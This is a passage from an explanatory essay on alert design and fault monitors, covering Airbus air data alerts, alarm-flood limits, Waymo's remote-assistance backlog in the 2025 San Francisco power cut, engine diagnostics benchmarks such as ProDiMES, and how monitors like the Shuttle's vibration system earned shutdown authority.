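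### What Airbus changed

ATSB's *Priority of NAV ADR DISAGREE alert* records one of three changes Airbus made, an August 2018 decision to rank the air data alert above the engine alerts involved. This would probably have helped the crew near Perth, because the airspeeds most likely still disagreed when the captain first asked for the alerts. If the crew had seen the air data alert first, they could have found the real fault.

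ATSB (2019) describes the other two changes. Airbus decided to remove the line about undue stall warnings because it applied only to theoretical cases that the company considered unrealistic in service. A crew who reach the alert late may still blame the wrong sensor, but they no longer have a written reason to dismiss a stall warning. Airbus also developed a red warning that all speeds are uncertain, which sends the crew straight to the airspeed procedure. It planned to fit this warning to new aircraft from 2019 and offer it for older ones with suitable computers.

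### What an alert should show

The procedure treated agreement among the airspeed readings as proof that airspeed was not the cause, but the strength of that evidence depends on when the crew check. Suppose nine in ten of these alerts come from airspeed and one in ten from angle of attack. Suppose one in 50 airspeed disagreements clears within seconds, and one in three within eight minutes.

If the crew check at once and the speeds agree, the odds of an airspeed fault against an angle-of-attack fault are 0.9 × 0.02 to 0.1, so airspeed has a 15% chance of being the cause. If they check after eight minutes and the speeds agree, the odds are 0.9 × 0.33 to 0.1, and the chance is 75%. The same displays therefore make an angle-of-attack fault more likely in the first case and an airspeed fault more likely in the second.

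Along with the remaining explanations, an alert should therefore show the readings that triggered it, whether the disagreement has since ended, and which action is safe. For the Perth flight, that could have looked like this:

| Content | What the crew would have seen at 07:03 |
|---|---|
| Raw evidence | All three airspeeds and angles of attack at 06:54:50 |
| Current state | Airspeeds have agreed since about 07:00 |
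| Possible causes | Airspeed error; angle of attack ruled out |
| Safe action | Fly by pitch and thrust, and obey stall warnings |

A history of earlier rejections would also help. In the three days before the flight, the flight computers had rejected the standby air data on three other flights, and nobody had reported a problem in the air. Three days before the flight, the same aircraft had shown an airspeed of about 250 knots while parked. The crew that day turned all its power off and back on, which seemed to fix the fault.

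If every alert included all this information, the alerts would not fit on seven lines. But the seven different alerts that appeared within 11 seconds near Perth all came from bad air data, so the screen could have shown the air data fault first and listed the engine, autopilot and control-mode alerts beneath it as consequences. When alerts have different causes, the system should rank them by how soon ignoring each one could do harm. An alert should also rank higher if its evidence may soon disappear.

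### How many alarms a person can handle

Control rooms in process plants have the same problem on a larger scale. Their usual limits on alarm rates come from the American standard ISA-18.2 and the guide EEMUA 191 (*Alarm Systems*, fourth edition, 2024). The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) draws on both to define an alarm flood as a higher rate than an operator can effectively manage, for example more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

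The limits are much lower in normal operation. According to a comparison by IChemE (2021), the acceptable average is one alarm every ten minutes in the international standard IEC 62682 and slightly lower in EEMUA 191. A table from Emerson, a maker of control systems, adds a target of keeping alarm floods to less than 1% of the time, or about 14 minutes a day. It also suggests giving about 80% of alarms low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, since a high priority means little if most alarms have it.

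Direct evidence for a limit of ten alarms in ten minutes is hard to find, and the number looks more like a working rule than a measured limit. IChemE's definition gives it only as an example, and Emerson presents its values as typical targets. A single limit is unlikely to suit every control room, because alarms differ in how much work they cause. Ten alarms in ten minutes keep an operator busy two thirds of the time if each takes 40 seconds to handle, but at 90 seconds each, five minutes of work remain when the ten minutes are over.

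Only seven different alerts, fewer than the flood limit, overloaded the Perth crew because they also had to fly the aircraft. Counting alarms helps find badly designed systems, but a count below the limit does not show that a person can cope.

Cutting the number of alarms can leave operators less aware of the state of the plant. According to the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016), meeting EEMUA 191 can mean reducing alarms by a factor of ten, and companies struggle to do this while maintaining that awareness. Grouping alarms by cause is safer than deleting them because the details remain available.

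### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

A person who handles requests from a fleet of self-driving cars can be overloaded even if each car rarely sends one. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions and blocked traffic.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that they may proceed. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution when its service was small. During a power cut in which no sensor failed, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, and so many asked for confirmation at once that the answers came late.

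Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to its state regulator that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had few problems in the first hours, but at about 5 pm requests rose far above normal, and some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

The filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car apparently could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of them, the car drove on by itself; in the rest, staff or emergency workers had to retrieve it. The total includes stops in ordinary congestion, so it does not show how many cars were waiting at dark signals. A summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but Waymo's figure is for stops, and some cars stopped more than once.

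Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5:46 pm the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. SFCTA says that robotaxis delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires. Waymo's phone line for emergency services was also overloaded. City staff called it 31 times, and The Voice of San Francisco reports that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

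CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* gives another explanation, that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Waymo's account fits the record better, because the trouble grew hours after the first lights went out and nearly all the stopped cars later continued without anyone retrieving them. Some cars may still have lost their connection, since a local network failure and a backlog of requests can happen together.

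### Counting requests and operators

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reported about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one agent for every 43 cars, or about 19 for 800 cars. Seven companies, including Waymo, refused to tell US Senator Edward J. Markey how often their cars request help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, so the rates below are invented.

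Suppose N cars each drive for D minutes between requests, and c operators take s minutes over each request. If requests arrive faster than the operators can answer them, the operators are always busy and answer c/s requests per minute. Each car's cycle of driving, waiting and getting an answer takes D + W + s minutes, so the fleet makes N/(D + W + s) requests per minute. Once the queue is steady, the two rates are equal, which gives

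W = Ns/c − D − s

If 20 operators serve 800 cars and each request takes one minute, the operators can answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car sends a request once every two hours, which keeps the operators busy a third of the time. In a power cut, each car sends a request after every 20 minutes of driving, which would produce about 40 requests a minute if no car had to wait.

| Situation | Average wait | Cars waiting |
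|---|---|---|
| Normal day | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Power cut | 19 minutes | 380 |
| Power cut, 30 operators | 5.7 minutes | 170 |
| Power cut, 300 cars on the road | Close to zero | Close to zero |
| Power cut, a request every 80 minutes | Close to zero | Close to zero |

The queue grows quickly at first, with about 150 cars waiting after ten minutes, so an operations centre has little time to notice and react. Even with 50% more operators, the wait would still be well above the two minutes that made asking worthwhile in the earlier example. Getting it below two minutes would take 35 operators, all available at once.

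One agent for 43 cars is a reasonable ratio if the cars need help at different times. During the power cut, hundreds of cars needed help with the same question within the same hour. This is the common-cause problem again, except that the shared cause overloaded the operators instead of disabling the sensors.

Reducing requests works better than adding staff because the answer is nearly the same for every car. Waymo told its regulator that it can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars the context they lacked and reduces their requests. It has also added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. Suspending service earlier would have helped too, although cars with passengers still have to finish their trips (see the row with 300 cars).

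The order in which requests are answered also matters. If ten of the 380 waiting cars are blocking emergency vehicles, a first-come, first-served queue may leave them there for 19 minutes, while answering them first takes half a minute. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith suspected that poor handling of requests had added to the delays caused by the shortage of staff. Smith also noticed that robotaxis were blocking one another, so the first car to move should sometimes be the one that frees several others. Waymo has since told the city that it is introducing a form of triage.

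Some experts want regulators to demand more. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for backup remote operations in case of a catastrophic failure. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a company that mishandles a blackout should have to prove it can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could increase requests, cut the network and block the roads all at once.

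The fix for dark signals does not cover every event that affects many cars at once. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power. Floods stalled several more in November 2026, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026). Neither report shows that a backlog of requests caused these incidents.

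### When the answer is wrong

A person can answer promptly and still be wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote agent whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended. The NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, reports that there was no crash. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

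Waymo's remote agents give advice and do not drive. The company says its cars can reject that advice, and the other firms that Senator Markey questioned gave similar assurances. In this case the car had stopped correctly, and one wrong word from a remote agent made it go.

The car could have treated the two possible answers differently. A "yes" should be enough to keep it waiting, since a needless "yes" causes only a short delay. But a "no" that contradicts the car's own evidence should need a second check, such as a fresh look at the stop arm, because a wrong "no" could injure a child. Using a second agent for that check would help less during a surge, because each such request would then take up two people.

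### Where a car should wait

An automated car that cannot continue should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that keeps the danger low. Companies told Markey's office that their cars typically pull over if they cannot reach a remote assistant in time. Fortune (2025) describes cars in San Francisco that instead stopped in the middle of junctions, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

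When a car awaiting remote help pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, Smith objects to counting the stop as a minimal risk condition. The term comes from SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, and Smith has argued for years that it needs a minimum requirement for which stops qualify. A level 4 car must be able to reach a safe state without a person's help, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. Smith says level 3 is arguably the right label for a car that stops this way. The label matters because a level 4 car has no driver on board to take over.

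But a ban on stopping in a lane would go too far, because a car that has lost its steering or can no longer detect what is in the next lane may be safest braking where it is. The standard could instead require the best stop that the car's remaining equipment allows. A car with working sensors and a clear path to the kerb would then not be allowed to stop in its lane. Most of the cars at dark signals were in that position until traffic closed in around them.

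If the main computer fails, an on-board backup can steer the car to the roadside without a network connection or a free operator, much as the simple controller takes over in a Simplex design. But the main computers were working in San Francisco, so a backup would not have taken over. Even if one had, it would also have waited if it followed the same rule about confirmation.

The cars needed a rule for what to do when no answer came. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and blamed regulators for requiring one. Whatever the cause, a car has to be able to decide on its own to leave the junction.

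A timer would be enough in many cases. Suppose that any of the 800 cars in the example that gets no answer within two minutes drives to the kerb and parks until the power returns. Cars would keep leaving the road until about 460 remained, few enough for the operators to answer each request within two minutes. Around 340 would then be parked, and only 40 would be waiting at junctions at any moment, compared with 380 without the timer. A car must start moving while it still has room to reach the kerb, so in heavy traffic the limit may have to be much shorter than two minutes.

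## Testing a monitor before giving it authority

A car that parks itself when no remote agent answers acts without a person's approval, and so does an engine controller that enforces a redline. Before engineers give a monitor that kind of authority, they need to know how often and in what ways it will be wrong.

The detection rate is the share of real faults that raise an alarm. The false alarm rate is most useful when given per operating hour. A monitor that analyses its readings 20 times a second makes 72,000 decisions an hour, so one error in a million decisions still means a false alarm about every 14 hours, if the errors are independent. Delay is the time from the start of a fault to the alarm, and engineers have to compare it with how long the machine can survive the fault.

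They also need a confusion matrix, a table of true faults against diagnosed ones, that lists sensor faults and component faults separately. The one below compares two invented monitors over 10,000 flights.

| True condition | Diagnosis | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (9,800 flights) | Healthy | 9,780 | 9,780 |
| | Any fault | 20 | 20 |
| Sensor fault (100 flights) | Healthy | 30 | 30 |
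| | Sensor fault | 60 | 25 |
| | Component damage | 10 | 45 |
| Component damage (100 flights) | Healthy | 30 | 30 |
| | Sensor fault | 40 | 5 |
| | Component damage | 30 | 65 |

Both monitors are right on 98.7% of the 10,000 flights, but a program that called every flight healthy would be right on 98%. Both detect 70% of the faults and raise a false alarm on 0.2% of healthy flights. Monitor A reports a sensor fault on 40 of the 100 flights with real damage, and if it may disqualify sensors, it will discard the evidence of damage on those flights. Monitor B makes this mistake on only five, though it also reports damage on 45 flights where only a sensor is faulty. If dismissing real damage is 20 times as bad as a needless inspection, B's misclassifications do less than a fifth as much harm as A's.

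Published scores can mislead in the same way. *An Integrated Monitoring, Diagnostics, and Prognostics System for Aero-Engines* (Pérez-Ruiz, Tang and colleagues, 2024) reports 94% overall accuracy on simulated jet engines, but the system detected only 57% of the faulty cases. The accuracy is high because most of the data come from healthy engines.

A score may also leave out the faults a monitor missed. In a separate experiment, Dahiya and Gupta tested their method on 10,707 sets of readings that contained a sensor fault, using Bolemant and Noethen's synthetic jet-engine dataset, Turbofan Sensor-FDI-Bench. The method named the right sensor in 89.4% of the faulty sets that raised an alarm. If, for example, half of the faulty sets had raised no alarm, it would have named the right sensor in only about 45% of all faulty sets. The dataset's labelled faults are all in the sensors, so the experiment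 could not show how often the method would mistake sudden damage for a sensor fault.

### Seeded faults and shared benchmarks

Real faults are rare and their true cause is often uncertain, so engineers create faults on purpose, a practice they call seeding. They can damage a part, feed a false signal into a running machine, or alter recorded readings, which is what the fault software for cameras, lidar and radar does.

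Adding a fault to an old recording is the easiest way to test a monitor, but the recorded machine cannot react to the fault. In Kobayashi and Simon's simulation, an error in the core-speed reading made the controller move the vanes. The same error added to a recording would not change the recorded vane positions, so the fault would be easier to diagnose than in a real engine.

Deliberately damaging a part gives the most realistic test but may be too dangerous. *The DX Competition 2025 and Its Benchmarks* (Pill, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes three shared problems for comparing diagnosis methods. The first is the petrol engine that Mohammadi and colleagues used. The second is LUMEN, a rocket engine at the German Aerospace Center. A seeded fault could destroy it, so its fault data have to come from simulations. The third is a simulated steam line in a power-plant boiler, with 16 process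 and sensor faults as well as cyberattacks. Competitors receive training data only from the steam line's normal operation.

A shared benchmark is most useful when the organisers keep the test data secret. Pill and colleagues note that in an earlier contest on a combustion engine, methods generally did better on the training data than on data the organisers had held back. In the 2025 petrol-engine contest, even the winning entry had a high false alarm rate on unseen data.

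Seeding also covers only the faults testers think of. A test with a single short spike, for example, would not have exposed the flaw behind the pitch-downs on flight 72.

### ProDiMES

NASA's benchmark for jet engines, the Propulsion Diagnostic Method Evaluation Strategy (ProDiMES), mixes the faults that a monitor most needs to tell apart. *Aircraft Engine Gas Path Diagnostic Methods* (Simon, Borguet and colleagues, 2013) explains that before NASA released it in 2009, researchers tested their methods on different engines and scored them in different ways, so nobody could compare the results. ProDiMES simulates a fleet of airliner engines, each with its own wear and flight conditions, and records readings from 11 sensors once at take-off and once in cruise on every flight.

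The simulator can produce 18 faults, five in the compressors and turbines, two in actuators and 11 in sensors. A fault either appears at full size between flights or grows over several flights. In the blind test, researchers receive readings from about 10,000 engines over 50 flights each and send their diagnoses to NASA, which keeps the answers. An engine has at most one fault, and the first ten flights are always healthy so that a program can learn what is normal for that engine. No method may raise more than one false alarm per 1,000 flights.

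The test scores each flight separately and counts only the first 10 flights of an abrupt fault or the first 15 of a growing one. A method that detects an abrupt fault from the fifth flight onward therefore scores 60% for that fault.

NASA and two universities entered four methods:

| Method | Faulty flights detected | Right part named | Wrong part named | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend check, then best match to a model's fault patterns | 44.7% | 43.4% | 1.35% | 4.9 flights |
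| Same trend check, then a neural network | 44.7% | 43.7% | 1.04% | 4.9 flights |
| Kalman filter with a test for sudden jumps | 50.9% | 46.7% | 4.15% | 4.0 flights |
| Bank of estimators, one for each fault | 51.9% | 45.2% | 6.78% | 4.2 flights |

All four methods raised a false alarm about once in 1,070 to 1,090 flights. The bank of estimators detected the most faults but named the wrong part on 13% of the flights where it detected one, compared with 2% for the neural network. Simon and colleagues suggest that the methods with higher detection rates may be finding smaller faults earlier, when their patterns are harder to distinguish from noise, but did not test this. The first two methods share a detector and scored nearly the same, so the learned classifier had little advantage over the model-based one.

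The column for wrong parts doesn't separate mistakes by type, so confusing two temperature sensors counts the same as reporting a damaged turbine as a bad thermometer. Engineers would need the full confusion matrix before relying on any of these methods to disqualify a sensor.

An airline whose engines make a combined 2,000 flights a day would get about two false alarms a day at the permitted rate, which analysts on the ground could probably handle. If each alarm shut down an engine, a twin-engined aircraft would have one shut down needlessly about once every 500 flights.

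Later methods improved the scores. Pérez-Ruiz, Tang and Loboda (2021), in *Aircraft Engine Gas-Path Monitoring and Diagnostics Framework*, trained one classifier to recognise healthy engines and all 18 faults, combining detection and diagnosis in one step. A second method, less sensitive to noise, decides the close cases. In the blind test, the two together detected about 56% of faulty flights, 3.8 percentage points more than the best 2013 entry, after an average delay of about 3.3 flights. They named the wrong part on only 0.3% of faulty flights. These were the best overall results published by then, but the combined method still missed more than 80% of flights with a fault in the core-speed sensor or in either of two pressure sensors.

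The blind test follows each engine for only 50 flights, too few for its wear to change much. When Pérez-Ruiz and colleagues ran the 2021 method on simulated engines with early, lasting faults, its accuracy fell from 60% at the start to 39% at flight 500 and 9% at flight 5,000. By the end, it attributed most cases to the high-pressure compressor, whatever the real fault was.

Their 2024 method refits its model of each engine to the latest 200 flights. It leaves out flights on which it diagnosed a fault, and stops refitting after diagnosing the same fault three times within ten flights, to keep the fault out of the reference. The method's errors did not grow as the engines aged. However, the 94% accuracy includes a large majority of healthy cases, while the 9% comes only from engines with early faults, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The 2024 test was also not blind.

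Real engines would be harder to diagnose than those in ProDiMES. Researchers who used it asked for versions with missing data, stray readings, intermittent faults, simultaneous faults and overhauls that restore performance. They also wanted fewer sensors, because many engines have none between the low-pressure and high-pressure compressors.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a monitor has completed n independent runs without a false shutdown. If the true probability of one is p per run, the chance of such a clean record is

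(1 − p)ⁿ

To get a 95% upper bound, engineers find the p for which this chance is only 5%. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on false shutdowns |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 10 |
| 400 | About 1 in 130 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Engineers therefore need about 30,000 runs without a false shutdown to show that false shutdowns happen in fewer than one run in 10,000. If each run is an eight-and-a-half-minute rocket firing, that takes 4,250 hours. A single false shutdown raises the requirement to about 47,000 runs. The bound for missed faults works the same way, so a monitor that catches all 30 seeded faults of one kind may still miss up to about one in ten faults of that kind.

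Testing is impractical for the rarest events. Demonstrating the one-in-a-billion rate that Airbus calculated for the A330 would take 3 billion flight hours without a pitch-down, or about 820 years for 1,000 aircraft each flying ten hours a day.

The runs must also be independent. Suppose engineers complete 30,000 clean runs on only ten engines, and the false shutdowns come from a wiring flaw that only some engines have. The test then amounts to ten samples, and up to 26% of the fleet could have the flaw. Changing the software also weakens the evidence, because the earlier runs tested a different program.

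### Replayed data and analysis

Recordings can supply many of the missing runs. An airline with 100 aircraft that each fly four times a day records 30,000 flights in 75 days. Engineers can feed these recordings to a new monitor and investigate each alarm. They can also replay the recordings after every software change.

Replaying recorded data through a monitor cannot show what would have happened after the monitor acted. If the monitor would have shut down an engine two minutes into a flight, the rest of the recording still comes from a flight in which the engine kept running. Recordings may also lack detail that the monitor receives in operation. The recorder on flight 72 stored the angle of attack once a second, while the flight computers compared the sensors 25 times a second, so a replay could miss some of the spikes. A clean replay is also weak evidence of how the monitor will handle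 new sensors, unfamiliar weather or a failure that has never happened.

Engineers can use the rates of simpler events to estimate how often a rare combination will occur. Suppose a shutdown requires three sensors to agree, and none has given a false vote in 400 test runs. Across the three sensors, that makes 1,200 clean runs, so the upper bound on each sensor's false-vote rate is 3/1,200, or 0.25%. If the sensors fail independently, the chance of three false votes together is at most 0.0025³, about one in 64 million.

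If 5% of false votes have a cause that affects all three sensors, the bound rises to 0.05 × 0.0025, or one in 8,000. Almost all of the risk then depends on the 5% figure, which the test runs did not measure. An analysis can also omit a failure, as Airbus's did for the A330.

### How the Shuttle's vibration monitor gained authority

NASA used ground tests, analysis and a gradual introduction in flight when it added a vibration monitor to the Shuttle's main engines. Each engine had two high-pressure pumps, which turned at about 34,000 and 23,000 revolutions per minute. A damaged blade or bearing can make such a pump vibrate before it fails, but a faulty vibration sensor can produce a similar reading.

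An earlier monitor, the Flight Accelerometer Safety Cutoff System, judged the pumps by their overall vibration. Davidson and Stephens, in *Advanced Health Management System for the Space Shuttle Main Engine*, write that it worked well in ground tests. But data from mission STS-32R contained noise on several accelerometers at once. If the monitor had been active, it would have classified this noise as a failing pump and shut down a healthy engine. NASA put its use in flight on hold indefinitely.

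The new monitor looks for vibration at the pump's rotation frequency, about 570 turns a second for the fuel pump. It also checks each accelerometer before using its reading. The checks include how strong the vibration is at that frequency, how much noise surrounds it and how closely the reading matches those of neighbouring sensors. A real imbalance should stand out at the rotation frequency, while electrical noise often spreads over many frequencies.

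Each pump has three accelerometers, and the monitor works as follows:

1. It disqualifies any accelerometer that fails the checks.
2. If three remain, all three must vote for a shutdown. If two remain, both must.
3. If fewer than two remain, it turns off the vibration redline for that pump.

A lone accelerometer therefore cannot stop an engine the way the last working thermometer did on STS-51-F. But a pump with two bad accelerometers has no vibration protection. The redline also stays off for about five seconds after the engine starts, until the vibration signal settles.

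NASA expanded the monitor's authority in stages:

| Stage | Authority |
|---|---|
| Ground tests from October 1996 | Could stop the engine |
| STS-116, December 2006 | Monitored one engine but could not stop it |
| STS-117, June 2007 | Could stop one engine |
| STS-118, planned for August 2007 | Could stop any of the three |

NASA's *Space Shuttle Main Engine Advanced Health Management System* (2007) is the source for the flight dates. It states that the monitor analysed the readings 20 times a second and worked as intended on the first two flights.

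*Space Shuttle Main Engine* (Singer, 1999) reports that the sensor-checking logic had gone through more than 400 test cases. Davidson and Stephens count more than 400 ground tests with no erroneous shutdown, though the two counts may include some of the same tests. By the 3/n rule, 400 clean tests put the false shutdown rate below about 0.75% per engine firing, which is a weak guarantee for a crewed launch with three engines. NASA would have needed about 7,900 clean tests to show a rate as low as the 0.038% that Howell calculated for the old temperature sensors.

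The flight in monitor-only mode added just one more engine firing to this total. It was still worth doing, because the earlier monitor had also worked on the ground and then encountered unexpected noise in flight. Activating the new monitor on only one engine at first meant that a flaw shared by all the monitors could not needlessly stop the other two engines.

The case for activating the monitor also rested on analysis. Davidson and Stephens report a predicted reduction of about 23% in engine risk during ascent, calculated from a 1998 risk model. Such a reduction could not be measured over a few flights. They also planned a second computer that could reduce an engine's thrust instead of stopping it. Weaker evidence could justify this milder response.

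### What the rules ask for

Regulators also ask for more evidence when a monitor has more authority. The US Federal Aviation Administration sets out its approach for large helicopters in section MG 15 of its advisory circular AC 29-2C. Many helicopters have vibration monitors for their gearboxes and rotors. An operator may install one only for extra information, but needs what the guidance calls a maintenance credit to rely on it to replace or change an inspection.

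To get a credit, the applicant first works out how serious a wrong diagnosis would be. The assessment covers everything from the sensor to the decision, including any ground computer. For serious hazards, the guidance calls for direct evidence that the monitor detects the fault, such as service experience with real defects or seeded-fault tests. It also calls for a controlled introduction into service. A credit applies to a specific use, so evidence that a monitor detects worn bearings would not justify dropping an inspection for cracked gears.

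Industrial plants use a different measure. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, defines diagnostic coverage as

DC = λ_DD / λ_D

Here λ_D is the rate of dangerous failures in the safety equipment, and λ_DD is the rate of dangerous failures that its automatic diagnostics detect. The standard calls coverage of 60% low, 90% medium and 99% high. Suppose a pressure sensor has one dangerous failure per million hours and technicians test it once a year. Without automatic diagnostics, the average chance that it is in a failed state is about 0.44%. With 90% coverage and quick repairs, this falls to about 0.044%.

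Coverage depends on how often each failure occurs, so it can't be calculated by counting failure types alone. For nuclear pressure transmitters, drift monitoring covers 31 of 35 failure types, or 89%. If the other four caused 30% of dangerous failures, coverage would be only 70%. Coverage also doesn't account for false alarms or misclassifications. A diagnostic that flagged every sensor as faulty would have 100% coverage, so engineers still need the confusion matrix and a separate limit on needless trips.

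Monitors based on machine learning are also hard to fit into aviation's usual software rules, which require engineers to trace each part of a program to a written requirement. Engineers cannot do this for the individual numbers inside a neural network. The European regulator EASA published guidance in 2024 for machine-learning systems that assist people or work alongside them. In November 2025 it proposed formal guidance on trustworthy AI, with comments due by February 2026. When that consultation opened, the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE were still preparing ARP6983/ED-324, their joint process standard for machine learning in aircraft.

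The planned first version of the joint standard covers models that engineers train beforehand and leave unchanged in service. A neural network that learned to recognise engine faults on the ground could qualify. The observer that Taheri and colleagues designed for spacecraft would not, because its networks keep adjusting during operation, so the version in use would differ from the one engineers tested.
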